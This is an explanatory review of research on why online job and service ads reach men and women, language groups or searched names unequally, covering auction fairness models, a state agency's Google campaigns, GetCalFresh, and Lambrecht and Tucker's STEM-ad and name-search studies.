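The rule helps women at men's expense when the alternative for women is worth 10 cents, but it helps nobody when that alternative is worth 40 cents. Even a woman who was certain to click on the job ad would bring in only 20 cents, so the platform loses money on every woman who sees it. The cheapest way to treat the groups equally is then to stop showing the ad. Baumann and colleagues report that this happens once the alternative is worth about 35 cents.

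The paper's remedy is a second rule that keeps the total number of impressions the same as it would have been without the fairness rule. The platform then has to move impressions from men to women instead of cancelling them. In the 40-cent case, this raises the platform's loss from about 1.3% to 3.0% of its earnings. The paper says the platform should bear this cost, but warns that it could pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulation prevents it. The paper therefore recommends that auditors check how a platform achieves equality as well as whether it does.

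Counting impressions treats every showing of an ad as equally useful. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to ads that carry information people need to make sense of their own situation, such as health campaigns, and adds a penalty for withholding them. In the simulations, maximising earnings alone again leaves the disadvantaged group with too few impressions. When withholding the ad does serious harm, equal-delivery rules reduce that harm for a modest loss of earnings. Without such a rule, giving the harm a large weight can shift delivery too far and concentrate it on the disadvantaged group.

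### An advertiser that keeps its own balance

Baumann and colleagues make the platform responsible for fairness, while Nasr and Tschantz ask what a single advertiser could do without changing the auction. Their strictest rule limits the difference between the numbers of men and women the ad has reached. It applies after every auction, so the campaign would pass an inspection at any time.

Such a rule changes what an impression is worth. In their earlier example, the advertiser values everyone at 20 while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. Suppose the limit is one and the next three people online are a woman, a man and another man. If the advertiser bids 20 each time, it loses the woman, wins the first man for a profit of 15, and then cannot bid in the last auction. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then win both men, for a total profit of 29 instead of 15.

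The best bid is therefore the immediate value of the impression plus any change that winning it makes to future profits. The bid can be lower than the immediate value, because an advertiser that expects to see many more men than it is allowed to reach can bid less for each of them and wait for a cheap impression. Nasr and Tschantz prove that this formula gives the optimal bid and calculate the future profits by working through every possible imbalance between men and women.

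The simulations test the strategy on the Yahoo bids described earlier, with ten advertisers in each auction. The data do not record gender, so rival bids for men and women come from the same pool. Separate runs use invented bids that make women more expensive to reach. The cost to the advertiser is small when the limit is loose. It grows when women are both expensive to reach and rare, because rivals win the auctions for the few women available and the advertiser then has to stop bidding for men. The company running the auction keeps 99.3% of its normal revenue in the worst case and loses none in most cases, because an advertiser that overbids pushes up prices.

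The strategy requires the advertiser, or software acting for it, to know each person's gender before bidding. Google and Meta place bids for advertisers, so only they could offer the strategy on their platforms. Nasr and Tschantz also assume an unlimited budget, so they do not address campaigns that must choose between reaching more people and reaching a balanced audience.

### An auction that enforces balance

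Celis and colleagues redesign the auction to keep each group's share of each advertiser's audience within set limits. Their auction adjusts each advertiser's bid in a standard way to maximise revenue, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each combination of advertiser and type of user. The highest total wins. An algorithm searches for the amounts that bring in the most revenue within the limits. Advertisers can still pay more for some people than others within a group, for example for women who are already looking for a job.

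They use the same Yahoo data but treat two related search keywords as two types of user. Of 14,380 keyword pairs with overlapping advertisers, they select 3,282 with clearly unbalanced delivery. If every advertiser is forced to win both keywords equally often, revenue falls by less than 5%. Fewer than 5% of impressions would have to move from one advertiser to another, so advertisers' audiences stay nearly the same size.

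An example from the paper suggests why the cost is so low. One advertiser bids $1.01 for men and $0.99 for women, and another bids $1 for everyone. The first wins all the men and the second all the women, and the winning bids for one man and one woman add up to $2.01. If each advertiser instead gets half of each group, the average total is $2.00. Each advertiser's audience goes from a single gender to an even mix, but the total falls by only one cent because the bids were so close.

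*ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) reaches similar figures by training a neural network to design the auction. In one of its artificial markets, three advertisers compete for four users, and all three value two of the users more than the other two. Requiring each advertiser to have the same chance of winning comparable users reduces revenue from 4.04 to 4.00, or about 1%. Whichever advertiser wins the more valuable users still pays a premium for them.

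### Why the estimates differ

The percentages from these studies are not rival measurements of one quantity.

| Study | Who must keep the balance | How the groups differ | Cost of equal delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The platform, for one ad | Invented click probabilities, up to ten times higher for men | Up to about 4% of earnings from the affected ad spaces |
| Nasr and Tschantz | One advertiser out of ten | Same bids for both on the Yahoo data, invented price gaps elsewhere | At most 0.7% of auction revenue, plus a varying cost to the advertiser |
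| Celis and colleagues | Every advertiser | Real bids on two keywords | Less than 5% of auction revenue |

The loss depends mainly on how much worse the balanced allocation is than the one it replaces. In Baumann and colleagues' market, the platform gives up a sure 3 cents to show a job ad to a woman who will almost never click. In Celis and colleagues' market, one willing buyer replaces another. The loss also depends on whether it is measured in the platform's revenue or the advertiser's profit. Nasr and Tschantz's advertiser bears the cost of its own restraint, so the auction's revenue can hold steady while the advertiser's profit falls.

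All three studies also hold the other advertisers' behaviour fixed. Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay drop that assumption in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical paper in *Marketing Science*. In their model, an employer that values everyone equally competes with a retailer that values one group more, and both can change their spending in response to the platform's rules. Requiring the employer to bid the same for everyone can, on its own, weaken competition and, in some cases, widen the gap in who sees the job ad. A rule that also makes the platform top up the employer's bid or budget until exposure is equal may work better, and may even raise the platform's revenue.

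*New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, attributes the gain to advertisers' reaction to the rule. Without the rule, advertisers can avoid competing by concentrating on different groups. Once the platform guarantees equal exposure, they can no longer do this, so they spend more aggressively against each other. If real advertisers behave this way, the other studies overstate what equal delivery would cost a platform. But the gain is only a possibility derived from a model with few advertisers, and nobody has yet shown that revenue rises in a real market.

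### What the simulations take for granted

The skew in these simulated markets follows from differences the researchers put in. Baumann and colleagues chose the click probabilities, and the Yahoo data cover keywords, although the argument is about people. The simulations therefore cannot establish that real men and women differ in the ways the researchers assumed.

Different assumptions can produce the same skew. Baumann and colleagues' market produces a 90% male audience when women's average click probability is a tenth of men's. It also does so when women are just as likely to click as men but the alternative ad is worth 70 cents for a woman and 3 cents for a man. Women who saw the ad would have a CTR of about 28% in the first market and 84% in the second, where it would be worth showing the ad only to the women most likely to click. A real campaign's CTRs could therefore offer a clue to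 the cause, but only if each group's click probabilities were distributed as the simulation assumes.

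## A state agency's Google campaigns, one maximising clicks and one conversions

From April to November 2024, the state agency that advertised help for small businesses ran two campaigns on Google Search, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise conversions. Corpus and Koenecke analysed 31 weeks of data from each, which show what happened in practice rather than in a simulation where men and women click at different rates.

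### How the campaigns worked

An outside marketing vendor designed both campaigns. They showed text ads, with a headline and a short description of the agency's website, to people in the state who searched for business terms, which the vendor often paired with the state's name. Each campaign had an average daily budget of $65, and the vendor set an average target of $2.50 per conversion. A conversion was only a second click on the website, so it did not measure whether anybody went on to get help.

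The vendor owned the data, kept no documentation and released figures only in response to individual requests. Corpus and Koenecke report that this prevented the agency from checking its own campaigns for skew. The agency has since listed the data it will require from future vendors.

### What the records show

The table gives the male share of impressions among users whom Google labelled male or female.

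| | Maximising clicks | Maximising conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Male share over 31 weeks | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| 99% confidence interval | 54.8% to 55.4% | 48.0% to 49.1% |
| From week to week | Consistently skewed toward men | Moved in both directions |
| Group with the higher rate for the campaign's goal | Men (CTR) | Women, marginally (conversion rate per impression) |

The click campaign would have had to move about one labelled impression in twenty from men to women to reach both equally. The conversion campaign came much closer to an even split. Its overall delivery leaned slightly toward women by Corpus and Koenecke's own criterion, because its interval excludes 50%, but they report no consistent skew in either direction.

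Both descriptions of the conversion campaign can be true, because a small lean is hard to see in a single week. The widths of the intervals imply about 50,000 labelled impressions in the conversion campaign and well over 100,000 in the click campaign. In an average week, the conversion campaign's male share would therefore have a margin of error of about three points, more than twice its overall lean of 1.4 points. The click campaign's margin would be about two points, so a five-point lean would usually stand out.

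The interval around the 1.4-point lean is also too narrow, because it treats every impression as independent. One person may search several times and see the ad each time, and repeated showings to the same people provide less information than the same number of showings to different people. A five-point lean that persists for 31 weeks is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Testing the engagement explanation

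Corpus and Koenecke hypothesise that differences in baseline engagement rates skewed the click campaign toward men and the conversion campaign toward women, as in the worked example. They know of no theory that an advertiser could use to predict which group will click or convert more. They suggest that the advertiser may have to try different bidding strategies and record the skew under each.

The click campaign fits the hypothesis, at least in direction, and its spending gives a rough idea of whether the difference in CTR was large enough. Men accounted for 56.3% of the money spent on labelled users and 55.0% of the impressions, so the agency spent about 5% more per impression on men. Google charges per click, so spending per impression equals the CTR times the average cost of a click. If clicks from men and women cost the same, men's CTR was about 5% higher, though the interval for spending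 allows anything from no difference to about 11%.

A 5% difference in CTR would be too small to produce an audience that is 55% male in the simplest market from the worked example, where rival bids range evenly from 0 to 10 cents. Men's CTR would have to be 22% higher than women's. In the market where rival bids range from 3.5 to 5.5 cents, a difference of about 5% is enough. If a click is worth $1 to the campaign and the CTRs are 4.6% for men and 4.4% for women, the campaign wins 55% of the auctions for men and 45% of those for women, so its audience is 55% male. The hypothesis can therefore account for the size of the skew, but only if the auctions were close or something else also favoured men.

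The click campaign may have reached more men than women because more men were searching, but the records cannot confirm this. Both campaigns used the same keywords, so a surplus of men would have raised the male share in both. It could not by itself explain why the click campaign's audience was 55% male and the conversion campaign's 49%. For every 100 labelled impressions to women, the click campaign delivered about 122 to men and the conversion campaign about 95. The click campaign's ratio of men to women was therefore roughly 30% higher, and that difference would be the same whatever the mix of searchers, provided that both campaigns drew on the same searches.

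To explain this difference in the simplest market, the hypothesis requires that women who clicked converted about 30% more often than men who clicked, because the two bidding rules differ only in the conversion rate per click. If the auctions were closer, a smaller gap in conversion rates would be enough. Comparing men's and women's conversion rates per click within one campaign would help check this.

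The conversion campaign alone supports the hypothesis only weakly. A slightly higher conversion rate per impression among women should produce a slight lean toward women, and the overall figure shows one. In the simplest market, an advantage of about 6% would be enough to produce that lean. But Corpus and Koenecke say they do not observe the expected shift toward women in the historical data, and the figures leaned toward women in some weeks and toward men in others. The records fit a campaign that slightly favoured women about as well as one that had no steady preference and happened to finish just below 50%.

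### Why the comparison is not an experiment

The vendor set up the two campaigns to reach people, and nobody assigned searches to them at random. Google's *Set up a custom experiment* describes a tool for random assignment, which divides a campaign's traffic and budget between the original and a changed version. The advertiser can have Google randomly assign each user to one version permanently or make a new assignment at every search. With a random split, the two versions would face the same mix of men and women, apart from chance, and the same rivals at the same times.

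Without such a split, one campaign can take searches from the other. When several of an advertiser's keywords match the same search and lead to the same website, Google lets only one of them enter the auction. It prioritises exact matches over looser ones, and more relevant groups of keywords over less relevant ones. If the keywords are still tied, Google enters the ad with the higher Ad Rank, which depends partly on the bid. The agency's campaigns had the same keywords and ads, so Ad Rank would often have decided between them if the vendor ran both from one account.

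Suppose a woman searches for a business term, and the conversion campaign bids 6 cents to show her the ad while the click campaign bids 4 cents. Only the conversion campaign enters the auction, even if 4 cents would have beaten every outside rival. The click campaign's audience becomes more male because of the other campaign's bid. If this happened often, the two audiences would differ more than if the agency had run each campaign alone. Google makes an exception when a campaign's budget is too small for all the searches it could win. That campaign skips some auctions, which the other campaign can then enter. Each campaign's audience therefore depended on both campaigns' bids and budgets.

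The campaigns also differed because the target of $2.50 per conversion could have guided only the one maximising conversions. Corpus and Koenecke list the target among the settings common to both, but a click-maximising campaign does not bid toward a cost per conversion. The only price limit in Google's *About Maximize clicks bidding* is a cap on the bid for a click.

A target can change how much a campaign bids overall. Without one, a conversion-maximising campaign tries to spend its whole budget; with one, Google aims for as many conversions as possible at the target cost. If the target is too low, the campaign may pass up clicks that could have led to conversions, according to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*. Corpus and Koenecke warn that a low limit on the cost of a conversion can shut out groups that are expensive to reach. If women were more expensive to reach, the target could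 have reduced the conversion campaign's delivery to them and hidden part of the lean the hypothesis predicts. Different overall bid levels could also have changed the male share in one campaign but not the other, as in the worked example where a larger budget made the audience less male.

Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the reasons for the click campaign's skew because Google's bidding system is a black box. The records show how many people in each group saw the ad, how many clicked and what the agency spent, but not the click rates Google predicted, the bids of other advertisers or the searches the agency lost. So although men had a higher CTR, mistaken predictions or more expensive impressions for women could also explain the skew. The agency later split its budget by gender, which provides some evidence about prices.

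### Google's gender labels and the unknown users

The gender figures in these records all depend on Google's labels. Google may use the account details of people who are signed in, and it sometimes estimates the gender of others from their online activity. Google's *About demographic targeting* gives the example of Sarah, whose browser Google may place in the female category because she visits gardening sites read mostly by women. The agency's ads ran on Google's own sites, where Google bases its estimates mainly on activity on its own services.

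Labels based on behaviour could distort a comparison of click rates. Suppose Google tended to label people male if they often watched videos about running a company. Some women with a strong interest in business would then count as men, and their clicks would raise the male click rate. Male-labelled users could click more often than female-labelled users even if men and women clicked equally often. The distortion is probably small if most labels are right. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared Google's inferences with the answers of 501 survey participants. Google often showed no inference, but the inferences it did show were typically correct.

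Unlabelled users are a larger gap in the data. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these users are more likely to have a low socio-economic status or a non-binary gender identity, so they may not resemble the labelled users. Calculating the male share without them could hide or exaggerate a skew.

Corpus and Koenecke used simulations to see how much this could matter. They kept the labelled impressions as they were, assigned each unknown impression to a man or a woman at random and recalculated the male share. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of four assumptions about the unknown users:

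- Half are men. Corpus and Koenecke cite a Swiss survey that found no significant difference between men's and women's use of Google.
- The male share is the same as among the campaign's labelled users.
- The male share varies around that of the labelled users, following a bell-shaped distribution.
- 58% are men, which was the estimate for Google's users in November 2025 from SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic.

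The results stayed close to the original estimates when the unknown users were assumed to be evenly split or to resemble the labelled ones. The 58% assumption moved the results toward men. Corpus and Koenecke conclude that the labelled figures still give advertisers a sense of the direction of the skew.

This conclusion is safer for the click campaign than for the conversion campaign. Suppose unknown users received 30% of the click campaign's impressions. If half of them were men, men's share of the whole audience would be 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 50%, or 53.5%. If 58% were men, it would be 55.9%. For the whole audience to be evenly split, only 38% of the unknown users could be men. None of the four assumptions centres on a mostly female group of unknown users for this campaign, so the simulations could weaken its male lean but were unlikely to reverse it. The real audience could still have been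 mostly female.

The conversion campaign's gender split is much closer to 50%, with a slight lean toward women. If 58% of its unknown users were men, the whole audience would be mostly male if those users received more than about 15% of the impressions. Whether the campaign leaned toward women overall therefore depends on the gender of its unknown users.

Corpus and Koenecke also tried setting the unknown users' male share so that the whole audience would be 50% or 58% male, but the results reproduced the chosen number. They consider this approach reasonable only if the ad's labelled audience had the same gender mix as the platform's labelled users, which skewed delivery would prevent.

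### A food-benefit campaign in California

In an earlier public campaign, cheap results also conflicted with equal reach, but the groups differed by language. The campaign was for GetCalFresh, an online service run by the non-profit Code for America that helps Californians apply for food benefits, formerly called food stamps. The service advertises on Google to people who search for phrases such as "how to apply for food stamps". A conversion here is a submitted application, which matters much more than a second click on a website.

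*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) studied the service's advertising in San Diego County, where about 23% of adults below the poverty line speak mainly Spanish. With Google's default budget allocation, Spanish speakers accounted for only about 7% of conversions.

To measure the difference in cost, the team ran separate English and Spanish campaigns in the autumn of 2020. The Spanish campaign used translated keywords and reached only people who had set Google to Spanish. The two campaigns alternated in four-hour blocks and swapped time slots every day. Because they never ran at the same time, they could not enter the same auction, as the state agency's original campaigns could.

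When both campaigns maximised conversions, the average daily cost per conversion was 3.8 times as high in Spanish as in English. For the next two weeks, the team gave both campaigns a target of $2.97 per conversion, and the ratio fell to 1.4. The drop may not be entirely due to the target, because the two settings ran at different times.

The team also estimated how many applications a day would come in if the full budget went to one campaign that maximised conversions. Some Spanish speakers search in English and some English speakers respond to Spanish ads, so each campaign reaches both groups.

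| | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on the English campaign | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Whole budget on the Spanish campaign | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Based on these totals, an application cost about twice as much through the Spanish campaign, well below the ratio of 3.8. When a campaign brings in only a handful of applications a day, a few poor days can push the average of daily costs far above the overall cost. Applications through the Spanish campaign were more expensive on both measures.

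Koenecke and colleagues assume that a mixed budget would produce a proportional mix of these results. On that assumption, about 42% of the budget would have to go to the Spanish campaign for Spanish speakers to make up 23% of applicants. Applications would then fall from 39 a day to about 31. An algorithm set only to maximise applications would put the whole budget into the English campaign, even if every applicant counted equally.

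The cost may be higher because fewer Spanish speakers search for the chosen phrases. Google's quality scores may also be less accurate for ads in Spanish, or its minimum prices may be biased when no other advertiser competes for a search. The team could not test these explanations without Google's internal data. Alternating the time slots made the cost comparison fairer, but the campaigns still differed in their keywords, their ad text and the people they reached.

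The team asked 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between different ways of dividing the budget. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that, at the costs found when both campaigns maximised conversions, 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would prefer the division that produced the most applications. The rest would accept fewer applications overall in return for more from Spanish speakers. GetCalFresh later changed its Google budget to recruit Spanish speakers roughly in proportion to their share of people in poverty.

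## Field tests of a science-careers ad that women clicked more and saw less

In the state agency's click campaign, men had the higher CTR and also received more impressions. In an earlier Facebook campaign, women clicked the ad more often than men but saw it less. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, attribute the gap to other advertisers bidding more to reach women. Their study is the best-known field evidence for the competition effect.

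### One ad in 191 countries

The ad promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) on behalf of a small website on the subject. It showed a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". Lambrecht and Tucker ran it in 191 countries in 2016, with a separate campaign for each country, all open to men and women over 18.

The website offered Facebook up to 20 cents per click. At the end of each day, it paused the campaigns that had reached more than 5,000 people. If a campaign hadn't reached that many after a week, the website raised its offer, to 60 cents at most. It raised its offer in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones where ads cost more.

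The table pools the results from all the countries. The shortfall is how many fewer impressions women received than men.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's shortfall | CTR, men | CTR, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 13% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 25% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 31% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 27% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
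| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 16% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 20% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All ages | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 22% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Men received 56.1% of impressions. They made up an even larger share of the people reached, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did. The study's averages imply that the ad reached roughly 45% more men than women. This probably explains why Lambrecht and Tucker (2021), in *Algorithm-Based Advertising*, describe women aged 25 to 34 as 40% less likely to see the ad than men of that age, although these women received only 25% fewer impressions.

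### Clicks, time online and local prejudice

Women's click-through rate was about 25% higher than men's overall, and higher in every age group. When the researchers showed the ad to 152 Americans, men and women gave similar estimates of how likely they were to click. Both results count against the explanation that an algorithm seeking clicks favoured men because women were less likely to click.

Given these figures, a prediction that women would click less would have been wrong, but Facebook may still have made one, because the researchers could not see its predicted click rates. The observed click-through rate for women also comes only from those the auction selected, so high prices may have raised it.

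Women clicked on the STEM ad at a higher rate than men but saw it less, so a difference in CTR does not by itself predict which gender will see an ad more.

Lambrecht and Tucker next ask whether women saw the ad less because they were online less. They cite figures showing that women made up 54% of Facebook's users in the United States and 59% of its active users worldwide. Women also liked and commented on more posts. In the United States, Facebook's category for people interested in science or engineering contained 33 million women and 26 million men.

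However, the paper also reports that men held 56% of Facebook profiles worldwide, the same as their share of the ad's impressions, so by that measure the ad was hardly skewed. Neither worldwide figure is an ideal comparison, because the pausing rule gave small countries much more weight than their populations would. A better test would use the number of men and women active on Facebook in each country. The evidence therefore makes a shortage of women online less likely, especially in the United States, but does not rule it out elsewhere.

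A third possibility is that the algorithm had learned local prejudice, perhaps from earlier job ads in countries where fewer women work. If so, the gap should be smaller where women have better opportunities. The researchers compared countries using World Bank measures of women's employment and schooling and of legal and social equality. Neither these measures nor national income had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between the numbers of men and women reached.

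The gap in impressions was significantly smaller in countries where more women had secondary education, as the prejudice explanation predicts, but significantly larger where more women were in work. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and the analysis grouped all the countries without data with those that scored low. A comparison between countries also cannot detect a stereotype that Facebook's algorithm applied everywhere.

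### What other advertisers would pay

The remaining explanation is that ads cost more to show to women. The website had set the same maximum bid for men and women, so higher prices for women would have led mainly to lost auctions, which cost nothing. The average cost per click could therefore be almost the same, at 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 cents for women, even if women were more expensive to reach.

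Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers that wanted a good chance of winning an auction. Facebook gave separate suggestions for each gender, age group and country. The average suggested bid was 45 cents per click, and suggested bids for reaching women were about 5 cents, or roughly 12%, higher than those for reaching men.

To see why other advertisers might pay more to reach women, the researchers examined data from a large online retailer that sold items such as coat racks, picture frames and skateboard decks. The retailer had run matching social media campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping cart. According to the slides for Lambrecht and Tucker's talk *Algorithmic Bias?*, among people aged 18 to 24, the odds that a click led to an item in the cart were nearly three times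 as high for women as for men. Among those aged 45 and over, there was no clear difference.

Higher conversion rates among women would give shops a reason to outbid other advertisers for them. But the retailer is a single example, and purchases may not be the main influence on prices. According to Blumberg (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, media ad prices depend mainly on how much time a group spends with the medium, and heavier users are cheaper to reach. Television advertisers pay heavily for young men, while older audiences can be more expensive online. If the same pattern held for gender, women should have been cheaper to reach on Facebook, given the evidence that they used it more.

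### How strong is the price explanation?

The higher suggested bids for women fit the gap in impressions, but a 12% premium may be too small to explain it. In the simplest market from the worked example, rival bids range evenly upward from zero. If equal numbers of men and women were online in that market and Facebook's predictions matched the observed CTRs, the top of the range of rival bids per impression would have to be about 60% higher for women to give men 28% more impressions. Women's higher CTR would offset part of this, but the top of the range per click would still have to be 28% higher. A 12% premium could produce the same gap only if the auctions were closer than this market assumes.

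The pattern by age gives mixed support. This table compares women's shortfall in impressions with how much more Facebook suggested bidding for them.

| Age | Women's shortfall | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 13% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 25% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 31% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 27% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 18% | 8 cents |

The premium was highest for women aged 25 to 44, who also had a large shortfall. But women aged 45 to 54 had a larger shortfall and a much smaller premium than women over 55. The premium estimates are imprecise, so this difference may be due to chance. The retail explanation does not easily account for the result at ages 18 to 24, where the retailer's conversion gap was widest but the premium was close to zero.

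A more basic weakness is that suggested bids are not auction prices. Facebook did not disclose how it calculated them, and it later changed its reporting, which made the same data harder to collect. A suggested bid per click may also reflect how often people click. If women clicked less on most ads, each click would cost more even if their impressions were no more expensive. The paper's abstract states that the gap arose because younger women are a prized group, but its list of limitations describes the evidence on rival bids as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

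Later price data support the idea that women often cost more to reach. *Study reveals the existence of a hidden 'pink tax' in digital advertising* (2024), a news item about research from two Spanish institutions, reports that advertisers pay more to reach women, especially in highly developed countries. Ambition's *The Hidden Cost of Advertising to Women* (2024) puts the gap at 65% for the "hobbies" audience category, 53% for style and fashion, and 49% for travel. The researchers obtained prices for more than 4.5 million audience groups through Facebook's advertising software.

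Corpus and Koenecke report what the state agency actually paid for Google Search ads. When it ran campaigns aimed at one gender at a time, a thousand impressions cost more for women than for men, whether the goal was clicks or conversions. These figures don't come from the auctions that the STEM ad entered, but they make a price gap there more plausible.

Changing the budget also tests whether women are more expensive to reach, because an advertiser with more to spend should then win more of the auctions for them. *Discrimination through optimization* ran the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. As the budget rose, the share of men in the audience fell, with a correlation of −0.88 when the ad was open to all US adults and −0.73 when it was limited to randomly selected users. This conflicts with Tucker's remark in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately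 Seen by Men* that a larger budget would not change the proportion of women.

The budget test shows that men were the better buy for that ad at low budgets, but not whether this was because of their price, their predicted response or both. In the worked example with clustered rival bids, a larger budget also made the audience less male, even though men and women cost the same and differed only in men's higher predicted CTR.

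### The same ad on three other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites, and on Instagram and Twitter. The ads reached more men than women on all three platforms.

| Platform | Male share of impressions | CTR, men | CTR, women | Cost per click, men | Cost per click, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
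| Google's display network | 58.6% | 0.97% | 1.71% | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Instagram | 86.0% | 0.59% | 0.27% | $0.95 | $1.74 |
| Twitter | 55.9% | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |

On Google, as on Facebook, women clicked more and saw the ad less. But Google required the researchers to choose keywords, and they used phrases such as "science jobs" and "engineering careers". If men visited more pages that matched those phrases, they would have had more chances to see the ad.

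On Instagram, men had a higher CTR and a lower cost per click than women, so engagement and price could each have contributed to the extreme skew. The figures for women are unreliable because they are based on about four clicks (a CTR of 0.27% on 1,560 impressions).

Twitter reported only spending and impressions. The campaign paid about 71 cents per thousand impressions for men and 59 cents for women. These prices don't support the explanation that women saw the ad less because they cost more to reach, but they don't refute it either, since an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. The tests on other platforms are therefore better evidence that the skew recurs than of what causes it.

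### Facebook's response

Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president of ads, told Scientific American that campaigns may reach more men or more women for many reasons, including "how people respond" and demand from other advertisers. Facebook added that its delivery system was not the source of cultural prejudice about who suits a STEM career, and that an open market of advertisers determined the results. The company did not say how much competition among advertisers had contributed in this case.

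If Facebook's account is right, publishing the algorithm's code would not have revealed the problem. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that regulators would have found a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down. The skew would have come from the bids fed into it.

The researchers also tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules prohibited excluding either gender from a job ad, even though the advertiser wanted to reach both groups equally.

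### When a platform learns faster about some searches

Skew can also arise when groups respond alike and cost the same to reach. A platform needs data to judge a new ad, and it collects data faster on common searches than on rare ones. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) examine this on Google in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google needs 100 impressions to recognise that an ad is poor. People search for one name 100 times a day and for another 10 times a day. If every search displays the ad, Google stops showing it for the common name after one day and for the rare name after ten. From day two to day ten, only people searching for the rare name see the ad. After that, nobody sees it, so the skew disappears.

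By then, each name has had 100 impressions. But over the ten days, the ad has appeared in 10% of searches for the common name and in every search for the rare one. The researchers argue that fairness depends on this share of searches, and that equal totals can hide differences in it.

A 2013 finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney prompted their study. Google searches for names typically given to Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads for background checks than searches for names typically given to white Americans. Sweeney could not determine the cause.

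In 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker combined 62 first names with 14 common surnames, removed three celebrities and set up a Google campaign for each of the remaining 865 names. About half the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans. All the campaigns showed the same ad for jobs in the federal government and offered up to $10 per click. These were the results after six weeks:

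| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name, from Google's past data | 13,011 | 4,618 |
| Average impressions per campaign | 88 | 13 |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 95% | 74% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear | 11% | 22% |

Every quality score that Google reported was low. At the end of the six weeks, a search for a Black name was about twice as likely as a search for a white name to involve a campaign that Google still considered eligible, but white names had received far more impressions in total. The skew concerns the names searched for, not the race of the searchers, who might be employers checking job applicants.

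These results are consistent with differences in the speed of learning. Once the researchers accounted for how often people searched for each name, the difference in eligibility fell from 11 percentage points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Among names with the same estimated search volume, they found no significant difference between Black and white names.

The role of the quality score is less clear. Nearly all the campaigns without a score had never appeared, including most of those for Black names. Among campaigns with at least one impression, 19% of those for Black names and 11% of those for white names were still eligible. Almost all of these had a score, so a missing score cannot explain much of the remaining gap.

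Clicks and prices may also have played a part. The average campaign had a click-through rate of 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names, which the researchers describe as virtually identical. Pooling all the impressions instead gives 1.1% for Black names and 0.7% for white names. Google's estimate of the bid needed to appear on the first page of results was $11.21 for Black names and $12.15 for white names. Lambrecht and Tucker consider price a small part of the explanation, but accounting for this estimate alone reduced the difference in eligibility by more than a third, from 11 points to about 7.

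The researchers measured the skew at only one point in time, so they did not observe it shrinking. They infer that Google would eventually have rejected the ad for the rarer names too, because every score Google had reported was low.

In a smaller test, the researchers advertised a government website about employment law to people who searched for "discrimination" together with the name of a religious group. Within a day, Google had given low quality scores to the campaigns for "Jewish" and "Muslim", and both lost their eligibility. The "Jewish" campaign had received one click from 18 impressions, and the "Muslim" campaign no clicks from 20. Most of the campaigns for less-searched groups remained eligible after two impressions or fewer.

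In this case, the people who searched most often for help were the first to stop seeing a useful ad. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could pool what they learn about an ad across groups, so that no group would have to supply all the evidence itself.

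## Controlled experiments with paired ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Who sees an ad depends on who is online, what other advertisers bid and how the platform predicts people will respond. A paired-ad test isolates the effect of the platform's predictions. Researchers run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and goal, and change one thing, such as the picture. They then compare the audiences the two ads reached with each other instead of with the population.

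As an invented example, suppose 400 men and 600 women are online during a test, and other advertisers bid more for women. An ad with the same predicted response from everyone wins 50% of its auctions for men and 30% of its auctions for women, so it reaches 200 men and 180 women. Its audience is 53% male, even though its content played no part. A second ad with the same predictions would get the same audience. If the second ad's audience is 35% male instead, the number of women online and the rival bids cannot explain the difference by themselves, because both ads faced the same people and the same competition.

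Paired ads need equal budgets because a campaign's budget affects who sees it. In the budget test from *Discrimination through optimization* described earlier, the male share of the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. Two identical ads with unequal budgets could therefore differ by ten percentage points in the male share of their audiences.

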